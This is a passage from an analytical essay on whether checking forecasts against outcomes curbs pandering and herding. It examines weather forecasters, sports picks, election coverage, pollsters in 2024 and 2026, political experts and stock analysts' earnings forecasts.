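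Their main data are the picks of the *New York Times* sports editor from 1994 to 2000, which the economists Bryan Boulier and H. O. Stekler had collected. For each team they estimated a number δ:

editor picks the home team = α + δ × (1 if the team is at home, −1 if it is away) + γ × betting line + error

The left-hand side is 1 if the editor picks the home team and 0 otherwise. The betting line is the bookmakers' opening view of the game, sorted into ten bands. A team has a high δ if the editor picked it more often, relative to other teams, than expected from the betting line.

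The editor picked the Giants more often than the average team and the Jets less often. If the editor had been pandering to New Yorkers, both teams should have had a high δ. Gentzkow and Shapiro ran a similar test on six experts who made picks for the *Boston Globe* between 1983 and 1994. The experts somewhat favoured the local team, the Patriots, but they favoured at least one other team more and many others about as much.

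These results are evidence against one kind of pandering, flattering the fans. They are much weaker evidence about conformity, because the regression holds constant the betting line, which is a fair summary of what the public expects before a game. An editor who ignored all private evidence and picked the bookmakers' favourite every week would look neutral, despite conforming in the same way as the merger analyst who says "yes" because everyone is already 90 per cent sure. If the betting line itself favours popular teams, an editor who favoured them equally would also look neutral.

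The sample is also small for detecting a mild slant. Each team played 16 regular-season games a year, or 112 over seven seasons, so the estimate for one team could easily be wrong by several percentage points. Readers may like a local sports editor who backs the home team, but they may also suspect that editor of being a fan. An editor worried about that suspicion might slant forecasts against the Jets, much as home umpires in cricket seemed to favor the visitors. An average slant near zero could therefore result from two motives that offset each other.

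### Fair weather on baseball days

The *Times* has also supplied some of the best evidence that a quick check isn't enough. For part of the late nineteenth century, it produced its own weather forecasts instead of using the government's. Raymond and Taylor (2021), in *Tell all the truth, but tell it slant*, compared these forecasts with the home schedule of the New York Giants baseball team. The paper predicted fair weather 14.2 percentage points more often on days when the Giants were due to play at home.

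On those days the paper was more accurate about sunny weather and less accurate about rain. A forecaster who says "fair" more readily on the same evidence would produce this pattern, whereas better evidence should have improved both kinds of forecast. The slant was also larger when the Giants ranked higher, and smaller in the months with the least rain.

Readers could see for themselves whether it rained on the game, so the checking probability was close to 1. A wish to match readers' expectations doesn't explain the slant either, because a baseball game makes readers hope for good weather but gives them no reason to expect it. Raymond and Taylor find the slant consistent with the newspaper giving readers what they wanted. As noted under the theory's second premise, checks do much less when the audience enjoys the message for its own sake, as a fan can enjoy a promising forecast in the morning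 even if it rains that afternoon.

Readers would also have had trouble noticing the paper's slant. If the Giants played 60 home games in a season, the slant would amount to eight or nine extra forecasts of fair weather, and some of those would have come true. Anyone could quickly check each forecast, but readers could detect the slant only by comparing game days with other days, which they had little reason to do.

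This is the clearest case in weather and sport of telling an audience what it wants to hear. Caution can't explain it, because a cautious forecaster would have warned of rain when thousands of people planned to sit outdoors. There is also no reason a forecasting tool's errors would follow the baseball schedule.

### The wet bias

Modern complaints are about the opposite error. Olson (2014), in *Accuracy of three major weather forecasting services*, repeats a popular account that when the National Weather Service gives a 60 per cent chance of rain, the chance really is 60 per cent, but The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, tends to overstate it. Forecasters are said to have this "wet bias" because people remember the rain that ruined a barbecue and forget the dry day that was forecast to be wet.

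If forecasters overstate the chance of rain to avoid blame, the wet bias is pandering but not conformity. It rained in only about a fifth of the daytime periods that researchers have checked, so a forecaster who wanted to match people's expectations would lean toward predicting dry weather.

Bickel and Kim measured the bias by comparing 169,163 of The Weather Channel's forecasts with rain gauge records. They copied the forecasts from the channel's website every day from November 2004 to January 2006, for 42 places across the United States. The channel gave a 20 per cent chance of same-day rain 4,930 times, and it rained on only 5.5 per cent of those occasions. On average, its same-day forecasts gave a 23.2 per cent chance of rain, and it rained 18.0 per cent of the time. Forecasts between 40 and 90 per cent were well calibrated, so the bias was mostly in the lower forecasts.

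The channel's figure for a 12-hour day was the highest probability of rain in any single hour. The chance of rain at some point in the day is at least that high, so this method should have made the forecasts too low. But Bickel and Kim collected the same-day forecasts in the late morning and didn't count rain that had fallen earlier. If some of those forecasts still covered the whole day, part of the gap between forecast and observed rain comes from how it was measured. The next-day forecasts don't have this problem, and they overstated the chance of rain by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with 5.2 for the same-day forecasts.

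Fear of blame fits these facts quite well. A forecaster who says "5 per cent" looks foolish if it rains, and saying "20 per cent" reduces that risk. The excess in same-day forecasts was also larger from April to September, when people have more outdoor plans for rain to spoil, at 8.6 points against 2.9 in the cooler months.

Concern for the public can also lead a forecaster to overstate the chance of rain. The forecaster may think that getting caught in the rain does people more harm than carrying an umbrella unnecessarily. The forecasters who kept their high snow totals for New York in March 2017 reasoned similarly. But overstating the chance would be a poor way to help, because people who fear rain can already act on an accurate forecast of 5 per cent, while a roofer who would work at 5 per cent loses a day's pay if the forecast says 20.

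Bickel and Kim suggest a more mundane explanation, which they worked out with Bruce Rose, a meteorologist and software designer at the channel. Its forecasters edited the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than typing in probabilities. A program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. The program counted anything up to 29 per cent as dry, so it seems to have treated all low probabilities as more or less the same. This would also explain why the channel gave a same-day chance of 10 per cent only half as often as 20 per cent. Summer is presumably when forecasters most often add isolated thunder, so the software could explain the seasonal pattern as well as the barbecues could.

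The channel's staff rarely changed forecasts more than six days ahead, so those forecasts show what its computers produced unaided. The eight-day forecasts were too wet by 5.2 points on average, exactly as much as the same-day ones. This shows that a wet bias can arise without any wish to please viewers. But the two errors followed different patterns, so the staff may still have had such a wish.

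A viewer who recorded The Weather Channel's forecasts and the outcomes could have noticed the low-end bias fairly quickly. Over 30 same-day forecasts of a 20 per cent chance of rain, it would have rained once or twice, compared with about six times if the forecasts had been calibrated. Without a record, the bias is easy to miss because each dry day after a 20 per cent forecast looks like a success.

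### Are government forecasts more honest?

*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) is a much larger study that tests the other half of the popular account, that the government's numbers can be taken at face value. It covers almost 13 million rain forecasts for 734 weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010. The forecasts came from the National Weather Service, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather, a San Francisco company that sells forecasts to other businesses. The table shows how many percentage points the average forecast was above or below the actual frequency of rain.

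| Provider | Season | One day ahead | Two days ahead | Three days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service | October–March | −1.7 | −3.1 | −5.0 |
| National Weather Service | April–September | −3.0 | −4.5 | −6.0 |
| The Weather Channel | October–March | +3.2 | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| The Weather Channel | April–September | +0.6 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| CustomWeather | October–March | −3.0 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
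| CustomWeather | April–September | −6.4 | −1.5 | −1.7 |

The government's forecasts were too dry in every column of the table. Among its next-day forecasts in the warm season, only those of 10 and 90 per cent passed the test for good calibration, though those of 20 and 30 per cent came close. Forecasts from CustomWeather, a commercial company like The Weather Channel, were also too dry. The results therefore do not fit a simple division between honest public forecasts and commercial ones that overstate the chance of rain.

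Much of the government's error may come from how its forecasts were displayed and recorded, rather than from what its forecasters believed. The service's website left the space blank when the probability was zero, and generally when it was 10 per cent too. Bickel and colleagues recorded every blank as zero, because they thought most users would read it that way, so each blank that stood for 10 per cent was recorded 10 points too low. If three forecasts in ten were blanks of this kind, the average would fall by 3 points, which would explain the whole next-day error in the warm season. Explaining the 6-point error three days ahead would require six in ten, which seems a lot. Rounding may account for some of the rest. Bickel and colleagues found that the service's mid-range forecasts would be better calibrated with 5 points added, as if "40 per cent" covered everything from 40 to 50.

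The calibration test was also very strict. With 10,000 forecasts of 50 per cent, a provider fails if its forecasts are off by more than about 1.3 points. The test treats every forecast as independent, although one storm can bring rain to dozens of stations, and Bickel and colleagues acknowledge that allowing for this would widen the margin. A completely honest provider could fail with errors this small. Some of The Weather Channel's errors were too large to excuse in this way. When it forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain for the next day, rain fell 84 per cent of the time, more often than when it forecast 80 per cent.

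The service also had more skill. Its next-day forecasts had a skill score of 47 per cent in the cool season, against 42 for The Weather Channel, and 36 against 33 in the warm season. The service had an advantage in the western states, where the two providers' forecasts covered slightly different hours, but it was also ahead in the Northeast, where the hours were identical. Olson had credited The Weather Channel with slightly greater accuracy. Bickel and colleagues conclude that in most cases The Weather Channel added no skill to the government forecasts freely available to it.

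The Weather Channel's wet bias had changed in the meantime. In the warm season, its next-day forecasts had been 6.4 points too wet in 2004–06 and were now only 0.6 points too wet. In the cool season, the bias had grown from 1.4 to 3.2 points. The two studies covered different places, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But viewers presumably disliked unexpected rain as much in 2009 as in 2005, and it seems unlikely that fear of their blame would fade in summer and grow in winter. A change in the software or procedures could easily have caused both shifts.

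The Weather Channel also avoided forecasting a 50 per cent chance of rain, and this is the best evidence that it pandered. In the earlier data, its eight-day forecasts gave a chance of 60 per cent 4,082 times and 50 per cent only 95 times. Bickel and colleagues report that this was deliberate, because the channel believed that users would take 50 per cent to mean that it didn't know. But 50 per cent is a strong claim when it rains on about one day in five. The channel gave up a number that its evidence might support in order not to look ignorant, and Backus and Little's scientists avoid saying "I don't know" for the same reason.

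The substitute forecasts misled people more than the misunderstanding the policy was arguably meant to prevent. Rain followed the channel's nine-day forecasts no more than 32 per cent of the time, whatever number it gave, so a forecast of 50 or 60 per cent was never justified that far ahead. The case also shows that a software artefact and a wish to look good can both distort the same forecast. Computers produced the long-range forecasts, but the company had decided which numbers it wanted to avoid.

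Daily checks do little to discourage a habit like this. If the true chance is 50 per cent, forecasting 60 per cent worsens the average Brier score by only 0.01.

### Local forecasts in Oklahoma City

Local broadcasters depend on their audience more directly than a government office does, so one might expect them to pander more. For *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (1997), Brooks, Witt and Eilts recorded forecasts from three television stations, a daily newspaper and the National Weather Service in Oklahoma City between January 1994 and March 1995.

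Only two of the media outlets gave probabilities of rain, so the others' rain forecasts could not be graded. Some showed a cloud with a few raindrops underneath, or used phrases such as "kind of crummy" and "maybe, even rain". Such forecasts fail the first condition for a check, since hardly any weather would prove them wrong. They would suit an outlet that wanted to avoid blame, though a presenter may also just find percentages dull.

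The two outlets that gave numbers tended to underestimate the chance of rain. Rain fell on about 12 per cent of the occasions when they gave it no chance. They also forecast drier weather the further ahead they looked. One of them gave a zero chance of rain a week ahead on 140 days, and it rained on 20 per cent of those days. It rained slightly less often, on 19 per cent of days, when the same outlet gave a 20 per cent chance a week ahead. Both outlets' seven-day forecasts were less accurate than repeating the average frequency of rain.

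Pandering might explain why these forecasts were too dry, because a dry week is both what viewers usually expect and what most of them want, and by the time the day arrives they have heard six newer forecasts. Caution can't explain it, since it would have made the forecasts too wet. But a presenter who sees no sign of rain a week ahead may also put down a zero without considering how reliable that evidence is. Brooks and colleagues treat the bias as an ordinary technical fault. They recommend that long-range forecasts move toward the average frequency of rain instead of toward zero, and call this an easy improvement. They did not grade the government's rain probabilities, so their study can't show whether the local outlets did worse than the government.

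Temperature forecasts from all five sources, including the government, were too warm on average. When the National Weather Service forecast a low just above freezing, the actual low was most often at or below freezing. A forecaster shading numbers to protect the public would have erred toward forecasts that were too cold, because unexpected ice is the greater danger.

The temperature forecasts also show how hard it is for an audience to base a forecaster's reputation on outcomes. For the high temperature four days ahead, one outlet landed in the right five-degree band most often, on 28 per cent of days. It also had the largest average error, because it was badly wrong more often than the others. Brooks and colleagues remark that competing outlets could all claim to be the most accurate without cheating. An outlet that can choose its own measure of success has less reason to worry about having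 its forecasts checked.

When one source's forecast differed from all the others by five degrees or more, it was usually less accurate than the average of the others. Other people's forecasts contain information, so a forecaster who stays close to the consensus may be acting on good evidence. Agreement alone does not show that the forecaster is pandering.

### Why weather is a poor stand-in for politics

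Gentzkow and Shapiro's case rests partly on the contrast between weather forecasts and news coverage of wars and taxes. That contrast could not show that quick checks reduce bias, even if weather forecasts had none, because the two fields differ in many other ways.

Weather forecasting and war reporting also differ in the stakes for the audience, in how employers score the adviser, and in how strong the adviser's evidence is compared with the audience's beliefs. Weather forecasters have good evidence about tomorrow, and few people hold firm views about whether it will rain. Reporters covering a war often have poor evidence and readers with strong opinions. The model therefore predicts more honesty about the weather even if the public had the same chance of learning the truth in both fields. Weather forecasters also publish probabilities, which let them report weak evidence without contradicting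 anyone, and people rarely think less of each other for what they expect the weather to be.

One of these differences doesn't apply to the football picks, since little is at stake for most readers. But football also differs from politics in that bookmakers publish their own forecast of every game, so a reader can see immediately when a columnist's pick is far-fetched. Nobody publishes a comparable forecast for most political claims.

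Comparisons within a single field are more promising. One option is to compare forecasts made different numbers of days ahead, because the audience checks tomorrow's forecast tomorrow but has probably forgotten last week's. Longer-range forecasts are less informative, but Bickel and Kim point out that there is no reason for them to be less well calibrated, since a forecaster who knows little can stay close to the average. Yet the National Weather Service's dry error grew from one day ahead to three, and the Oklahoma City outlets' error grew over lead times of up to a week, as one would expect if weaker checks allowed more distortion. However, the forecasting tools also change with lead time. The Weather Channel's staff hand over to computers after six days. And contrary to the theory, CustomWeather's warm-season error shrank from 6.4 points one day ahead to 1.5 points two days ahead.

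The change at the *Times* is a better experiment, because the source of the forecasts changed while the city, the readers and the speed of the check stayed much the same. But because checking was quick throughout, the change is evidence about the forecaster's motives and not about the effect of checking.

Isolating that effect would require keeping the forecasters, the audience and the questions the same and changing only how easily people can learn who was right. A broadcaster could do this by starting to publish its own forecasting record in some cities and not in others. When Bickel and Kim studied The Weather Channel's forecasts, the channel did not archive them, so the researchers had to copy them down every day for 14 months.

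## Election news, polls, political forecasts and company earnings

The best-known evidence on checks and election coverage is Gentzkow and Shapiro's study of local television. It compares cities with more stations to cities with fewer, so it concerns rivals who might expose a slanted report, not outcomes that later prove a forecast right or wrong. Polls, political forecasts and company earnings forecasts can be checked against outcomes more directly, although the check works differently in each.

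### Speaking time in the 2000 election

Gentzkow and Shapiro used recordings of the evening local news in the 30 days before the election of November 7, 2000. The recordings cover 74 stations in 58 of the 60 largest American television markets. For each station, they added up the seconds during which viewers heard George W. Bush and Al Gore speak, and calculated

imbalance = (Bush's share of the speaking time − 1/2)²

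The imbalance measure is 0 if the two men spoke for equally long and 0.25 if only one spoke. Each additional station with local news in a market was associated with a decrease in average imbalance of 0.0057, about a third of a standard deviation. In a market with a 60–40 split in speaking time, that decrease would bring the split to about 57–43.

The estimate has a standard error of 0.0025, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.011. The estimate hardly changes but becomes less precise when Gentzkow and Shapiro control for region, population and income. The number of stations alone explains about 8 per cent of the variation between markets.

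Those controls miss some differences between cities with many stations and cities with few. One is whether the state was a battleground, since reporters had plenty of footage of both candidates where both campaigned hard. Another is the mix of viewers. If big cities have more evenly divided audiences, their stations have a reason to be even-handed that has nothing to do with competition. The data are also limited. With 74 stations in 58 markets, at least 42 of the market averages each come from a single station, and the station counts date from July 2002, almost two years after the election.

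Chance also tends to make a station look unbalanced if it covers the election very little. If a station airs ten clips of equal length, and each is equally likely to show either candidate, its imbalance will average 0.025. With forty clips, it will average 0.006. Gentzkow and Shapiro report that their result holds when they control for total speaking time, which answers much of this concern.

Equal time is a questionable standard of fairness. A clip of a candidate's blunder counts as time in his favour. The measure also doesn't distinguish which candidate got extra time, so a Texas station that gave more to Gore scores the same as one that gave more to Bush, although the theory predicts a lean toward what local viewers already believe. In their later survey, Gentzkow and colleagues write that a "centrist" selection of facts has no special normative status. If one candidate made more news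 in a given week, a station that split the time evenly might be protecting its reputation for impartiality, somewhat to its viewers' detriment.

Bush won a larger share of newspaper endorsements where he won a larger share of the vote. In the poorest quarter of states, he won almost 60 per cent of the two-party vote and almost 90 per cent of the endorsements. In the richest quarter, he won just over 40 per cent of the vote and less than 55 per cent of the endorsements. This fits the theory, under which papers should follow their readers on endorsements because no event can prove an endorsement wrong. But editors live among their readers and may share their views, and Gentzkow and Shapiro call the pattern "by no means conclusive".

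### How to tell whether pollsters herd

Anyone can check a pollster's final numbers against the result within hours of the last vote. Pollsters also have plenty of room to adjust those numbers, because they must decide how to weight their samples and which respondents are likely to vote.

Pollsters herd when they move a result toward other pollsters' results or don't publish one that is too far from them. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) models a pollster who gets a raw result from a sample, then works out a target from the consensus of other polls. A "herding percentage" represents how strongly the target pulls on the published figure. The economist Lionel Page, quoted in The New York Sun's *Flood of Polls Show Tied Race in Critical Pennsylvania* (2024), regards herding as a natural way for pollsters to protect their brands late in a campaign.

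Outsiders never see a poll's raw result, so they look for polls that agree more closely than random sampling should allow. In a tied race, a poll of 800 people has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points on the margin between the candidates, so it should show one candidate ahead by more than 2.5 points almost half of the time.

Few polls showed such leads in 2024. The forecaster Nate Silver counted 249 polls of the seven swing states with fieldwork in October. Of these, 193, or 78 per cent, put the candidates within 2.5 points of each other, as quoted in emptywheel's *Male Pollsters Shocked — Shocked!! — When a Woman Pollster Discovers Women Voters*. Silver expected about 55 per cent of polls to be that close even if all seven states were exactly tied. Hot Air (2024) reports that he put the odds against so many close results at 9.5 trillion to one. In Wisconsin, 33 of 36 polls were within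 2.5 points.

Those odds assume that every poll is a simple random sample, which few are. Many pollsters ask people how they voted last time and then weight the sample to match the last result. Suppose 85 per cent of a poll's respondents voted in 2020, half for each party, and 95 per cent of them are sticking with their party. The other 15 per cent are new voters who split evenly. If the pollster weights all three groups to their correct shares, the standard deviation for a poll of 800 falls from 3.5 points to about 2.0. In a tied race, about 80 per cent of honest polls would then come within 2.5 points, which is roughly what Silver found. The inputs are invented, and not every pollster weighted this way, but the example shows that the odds reach the trillions almost entirely because of the sampling assumption.

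The neuroscientist and poll analyst Sam Wang similarly warned in the Princeton Election Consortium's *Herding, or judgment?* that reweighting can look like herding and that outsiders struggle to tell the two apart.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research tested whether pollsters were copying one another in 2024. Many members of its task force work for organisations that run polls. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) found that swing-state polls in the last two weeks of the campaign had an average standard deviation of 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. The task force then compared each poll with the average of other polls in the week before its release and in the week after. A pollster who copies should land closer to the earlier polls, since only those were available to copy. Only one firm's polls were closer to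 the earlier ones to a statistically significant degree, and because the test covered many firms, that result could be due to chance.

The task force also weighted the raw responses from several dozen polls to the same demographics and 2020 vote. This narrowed the spread between polls to about the spread in the firms' published results. This is the best evidence that similar methods explain the agreement, because the task force had no reason to move any poll's result closer to the others.

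However, the before-and-after test can detect copying only if the consensus moves. The 2024 polls moved very little, so a pollster who shaded every result toward a tie would have been equally close to the polls before and after. Also, no test of published polls can detect the polls that pollsters withheld.

If pollsters herded in 2024, it did no obvious harm. The average error on the margin across 611 late polls was 3.3 points, down from 5.3 in 2020, and state presidential polls were the most accurate since 1944. Most of the remaining error was shared across polls, which on average overstated the Democrats' margin by 2.7 points.

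Polls can share a large error without herding, although such an error is sometimes taken as a sign of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) examines eleven exit polls from India's 2024 general election. On average, they gave the governing alliance 366 seats, but it won 293. The standard deviation among the polls was only 22 seats, and the book calls the ratio of the shared error to this spread a "herding ratio". The same ratio would arise if opposition voters had been less willing to talk to interviewers. The usual warning sign of herding is that polls are closer together than sampling error should make them, but these were further apart, since the pollsters' published ranges implied a sampling error of about 8 seats.

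### The November 2026 midterms

Three days before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the *Washington Post* reported that polls varied less than expected in 13 of 27 races, including the Senate races in Maine and Texas. In a passage quoted in Political Wire's *The Polls Have Been Unusually Similar* (2026), the *Post* suggested that pollsters were similarly correcting their samples to match the 2024 vote.

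The polls then mostly missed in the same direction, underestimating Democrats. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, calculates that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points on average, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998. They beat the polls in 18 of 22 Senate races, including by about 9 points in Texas and almost 10 in Georgia. Keeter (2026) points out in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* that the polls still got the overall picture right, since they indicated that Democrats would probably take the House and had a path to a Senate majority.

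Pollsters had underestimated Donald Trump's support in three presidential elections in a row. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) raises the possibility that their corrections for those errors contributed to the midterm error. Underestimating Republicans again would have made pollsters look incapable of learning, while underestimating Democrats would at least have been a new mistake. That would have given them a reputational reason to prefer whichever turnout model predicted more Republican voters. But the earlier errors were real, so they would also have had an honest reason to adopt such a model.

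Morris, who runs a poll, mostly blames the turnout models. In his September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15 points, close to the projected result of 14. He thinks the samples were sound and pollsters misjudged which respondents would turn out. Models that relied most heavily on people's voting history seem to have done worst.

The pollsters' errors also varied widely. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five pollsters in the six Senate races rated as toss-ups. The *New York Times*/Siena poll had an average error of 2.1 points and AtlasIntel 2.4, while Emerson's was 7.2. Emerson polled only four of the six races, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but there would not be a 5-point gap if pollsters all copied one another. AtlasIntel was also willing to publish an outlier nationally. It had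 Democrats ahead by 14.1 points when the average of polls had them ahead by 8.9, and the actual margin was about 13 or 14.

### Why one election night can encourage conformity

Suppose twenty polls of 800 people show a tie on average, and a pollster's own sample of 800 shows a 6-point lead. If the polls differ only by chance, the best estimate of the race is the average of all twenty-one, a lead of about 0.3 points. So a pollster who wants only to be close to the result should publish a lead near 0.3 points and give her own poll very little weight.

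Readers are worse off if she shades her result toward the average of other polls. They could have averaged the polls themselves, but they needed her original figure of 6. If every pollster shades this way, a late swing will hardly show in the average. Checking the accuracy of individual polls can't fix this, even if the check is certain to happen, because the shaded number really is more accurate. An economist who forecasts growth is supposed to combine her evidence with everyone else's, but a poll is useful to readers because it is a separate measurement.

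Pollsters who publish similar results can also share the blame for a miss, like the managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model. In November 2024 Ann Selzer, who had an excellent record in Iowa, published a final poll showing Kamala Harris 3 points ahead in the state. Trump won it by 13. Selzer had reported what her method produced, as readers should want a pollster to do. She was criticized much more than the firms whose polls in other states clustered around a tie.

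A long track record would protect a pollster who honestly publishes an outlier, but pollsters build their records slowly. A weather forecaster is tested hundreds of times a year, while a pollster faces one national test every two years. Polling ten states in the same election adds fewer than ten independent tests, because one faulty turnout model can skew all ten polls. Instead of staying close to other polls, a little-known firm may gamble on an outlier, as forecasters do when a contest rewards only the winner.

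Checking the method as well as the result is a more promising remedy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the official inquiry into Britain's 2015 polls found evidence of herding and recommended that pollsters disclose the adjustments they make between their raw and published figures. A pollster could go further and publish her turnout model before fieldwork starts, so that she couldn't choose it after seeing an awkward number.

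### Tetlock's experts

Pollsters publish numbers that readers can check against election results, but political commentators often don't. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades asking experts for forecasts precise enough to score. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers more than 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question offered three possible futures, such as a country's growth rate rising, falling or staying about the same, and the expert gave each a probability.

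On average, the experts did no better than someone who always gave the three possible futures equal probabilities, and worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the past. About 15 per cent of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of the events they called certain did not. The more often the media consulted an expert, the worse that expert tended to do. When Tetlock asked about failed predictions, many experts replied that they had been almost right, or right except about the timing.

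Commentators had little to fear from being wrong, but the study can't show that public scoring would have helped, because it has no comparison group whose forecasts were scored. The experts also gave their forecasts to a researcher who kept their names confidential, so they had no audience to impress at that moment. This makes pandering a poor explanation for their overconfidence, unless years of performing for audiences had turned it into a habit. They may instead have sincerely overestimated how much they knew.

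The finding about media attention also has two possible explanations. Producers may pick confident guests, who happen to be worse forecasters, or frequent appearances may make people overconfident. In both cases, the audience rewards something other than accuracy, and can do so for years because nobody checks the forecasts against outcomes.

### What the forecasting tournaments changed

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, paid university teams to compete at forecasting world events. The questions had deadlines and clear criteria, so forecasters could not blame a miss on timing. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers and others, won the competition. It recruited thousands of volunteers and graded their forecasts by the Brier score.

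In an experiment described in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), the project randomly assigned forecasters to receive training in probability or none, and to work alone or in teams. Both training and teamwork improved accuracy. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that training that took less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent over four years of tournaments.

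Selection probably contributed too. After the first year, the project put its top scorers, the superforecasters, into elite teams. They continued to do well, so their first-year scores can't have been mostly luck. The effect of their own skill is harder to separate from the effects of strong teammates and a flattering title, because the project chose them for their scores instead of at random.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of the incentive. Trained and untrained forecasters in those experiments all received scores, so the 6 to 11 per cent is what training adds when people are already being scored. Comparing the tournament volunteers with Tetlock's earlier experts doesn't isolate it either, because the volunteers were different people, answered shorter-range questions and could update their forecasts as news came in.

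The tournaments do show that people can forecast many political events considerably better than chance. This matters for the theory because if nobody had useful evidence about politics, a commentator who followed the crowd wouldn't be withholding anything. The tournaments also show that political questions can be concrete enough to check.

### Earnings forecasts and the date of the announcement

Few professions outside meteorology have their forecasts checked as regularly as stock analysis. Analysts at brokerage firms forecast the earnings of the companies they follow, usually per share. Commercial databases record both the forecasts and the earnings the companies later announce, so investors can rank the analysts by accuracy.

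Analysts' earnings forecasts have tended to be too high. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a 2001 study by Terence Lim that found analysts were more optimistic about small companies and those with volatile earnings and share prices. They also cite studies in which the bias shrank as the announcement approached. One would expect both patterns if checks restrain bias.

Suppose an analyst expects earnings of $1.00 a share and publishes $1.05. If earnings usually land within about 2 cents of an honest forecast, the first announcement will look suspicious. If the typical deviation is 20 cents, it will take about 64 quarterly announcements, or 16 years, for her average overstatement to reach twice its standard error.

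Lim argued instead that analysts flatter companies to get access to their managers, who prefer to talk to people who say nice things about the company. Analysts have more to learn from managers when earnings are volatile, so they flatter more then. Both explanations predict the same pattern, and both could be true. There may also be less flattery than the averages suggest, because analysts tend to stop covering companies they dislike. The remaining forecasts would then be too optimistic on average even if every one of them were sincere.

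Competition also seems to reduce bias. Lim's data suggest that bias is lower when more analysts follow a company, and Gentzkow and Shapiro mention work by Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales in which newspapers put less spin on company earnings when readers had many other sources. But large companies attract more analysts and more reporters, and their earnings are easier to predict anyway.

### Forecasts that companies can beat

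*The Walk-Down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) shows that analysts tend to start the year with earnings forecasts that are too high and then cut them until they are slightly too low. The company can then announce that it has beaten expectations, which investors like. The pattern was strongest where the company or its executives were about to sell shares and so had the most to gain from a pleasant surprise. In many cases, then, the bias changes sign as the announcement approaches, whereas checks alone should shrink it toward zero.

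Checking forecasts against reported earnings does very little to deter this last step. An analyst who expects $1.00 and publishes 98 cents will be off by 2 cents more than necessary, and nobody minds an error in that direction. She also keeps the goodwill of managers whose hints improve her other forecasts. Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management and Survival*, found that analysts who went from optimism to pessimism in this way were more accurate than others and less likely to lose their jobs. So pandering to managers may even improve an analyst's accuracy record, and an employer who looked only at that record would reward it.

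Career records also show that brokerage firms rewarded both accuracy and optimism. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, related forecasts to job moves between 1983 and 2000. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, so checking forecasts against outcomes had some effect. But among equally accurate analysts, the more optimistic ones had better careers. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts who covered companies whose shares their own employer had underwritten (sold to investors for a fee). The same was true across the profession during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

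Inexperienced analysts face an additional pressure to stay close to the consensus. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones. They were also more likely to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts, and after bold forecasts even when their accuracy was the same. Some analysts who disappear from such data have left for better jobs, which makes the results less certain. Still, employers seem to have punished inexperienced analysts for bold forecasts even though they could see exactly how accurate each forecast had been.

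## Outcomes that come late, stay hidden or depend on the advice

Companies announce their earnings every quarter, so investors seldom wait long to check an analyst's forecast. Advice about pensions, wars or new drugs may go unchecked for decades, and some advice has no outcome that anyone could check. Advisers can also influence whether their advice is checked.

### Results that arrive too late

When outcomes come late, the checking probability falls, because the audience has to learn the truth before it judges the adviser. Suppose clients have a 10 per cent chance each year of finding out whether a piece of advice was right. If they review the adviser after two years, they will know the answer 19 per cent of the time, and after three years, 27 per cent. The merger analyst who starts with no leaning is honest once the checking probability reaches about a quarter, so reviewing her after three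 years instead of two would be enough to keep her honest.

Postponing the review by a year does not help a client check a forecast of the sea level in 2060. The client could hold back part of the fee until the outcome is known, but to an adviser who discounts money by 10 per cent a year, $1,000 payable in 30 years is worth about $57 today.

### Luck and other noise

A prompt result may still reveal very little about the adviser. Suppose a client wants to know whether an adviser gets 60 or 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, and decides by whether her score is above or below about 65 per cent. For the client to misjudge either kind of adviser no more than 5 per cent of the time, the number of questions has to be about

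n = [1.645 × (√(0.6 × 0.4) + √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 243

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds 5 per cent of the time. An adviser who makes one forecast a month would need 20 years. After only 20 forecasts, the weaker adviser has a one in four chance of getting at least 14 right, which is the stronger one's average. The formula also treats the questions as unrelated, and related questions would tell the client less.

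This kind of noise makes it hard to choose an adviser, but it does less damage to honesty. Even if one result reveals very little, the adviser still improves her expected reputation by giving the answer she thinks more likely. But the improvement may be too small to matter. If the client thinks she is equally likely to be either kind of adviser, a correct call raises the estimated chance that she is the better kind from 50 to 54 per cent, and a wrong one lowers it to 43. An adviser who is 61 per cent sure of an unwelcome answer then gains only 2.4 points on average by giving it instead of the welcome one. If the client even slightly prefers agreeable advisers, that could cancel out the gain.

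Noise in outcomes is more harmful when the adviser can predict it. In late 2014 the Georgian currency fell sharply against the dollar, and many Georgians had to repay dollar loans from wages paid in the local currency. According to Devdariani (2022), in *Agency Problems in Political Science*, voters turned against the governing party, although the dollar was rising against every currency and an independent central bank was responsible for the exchange rate.

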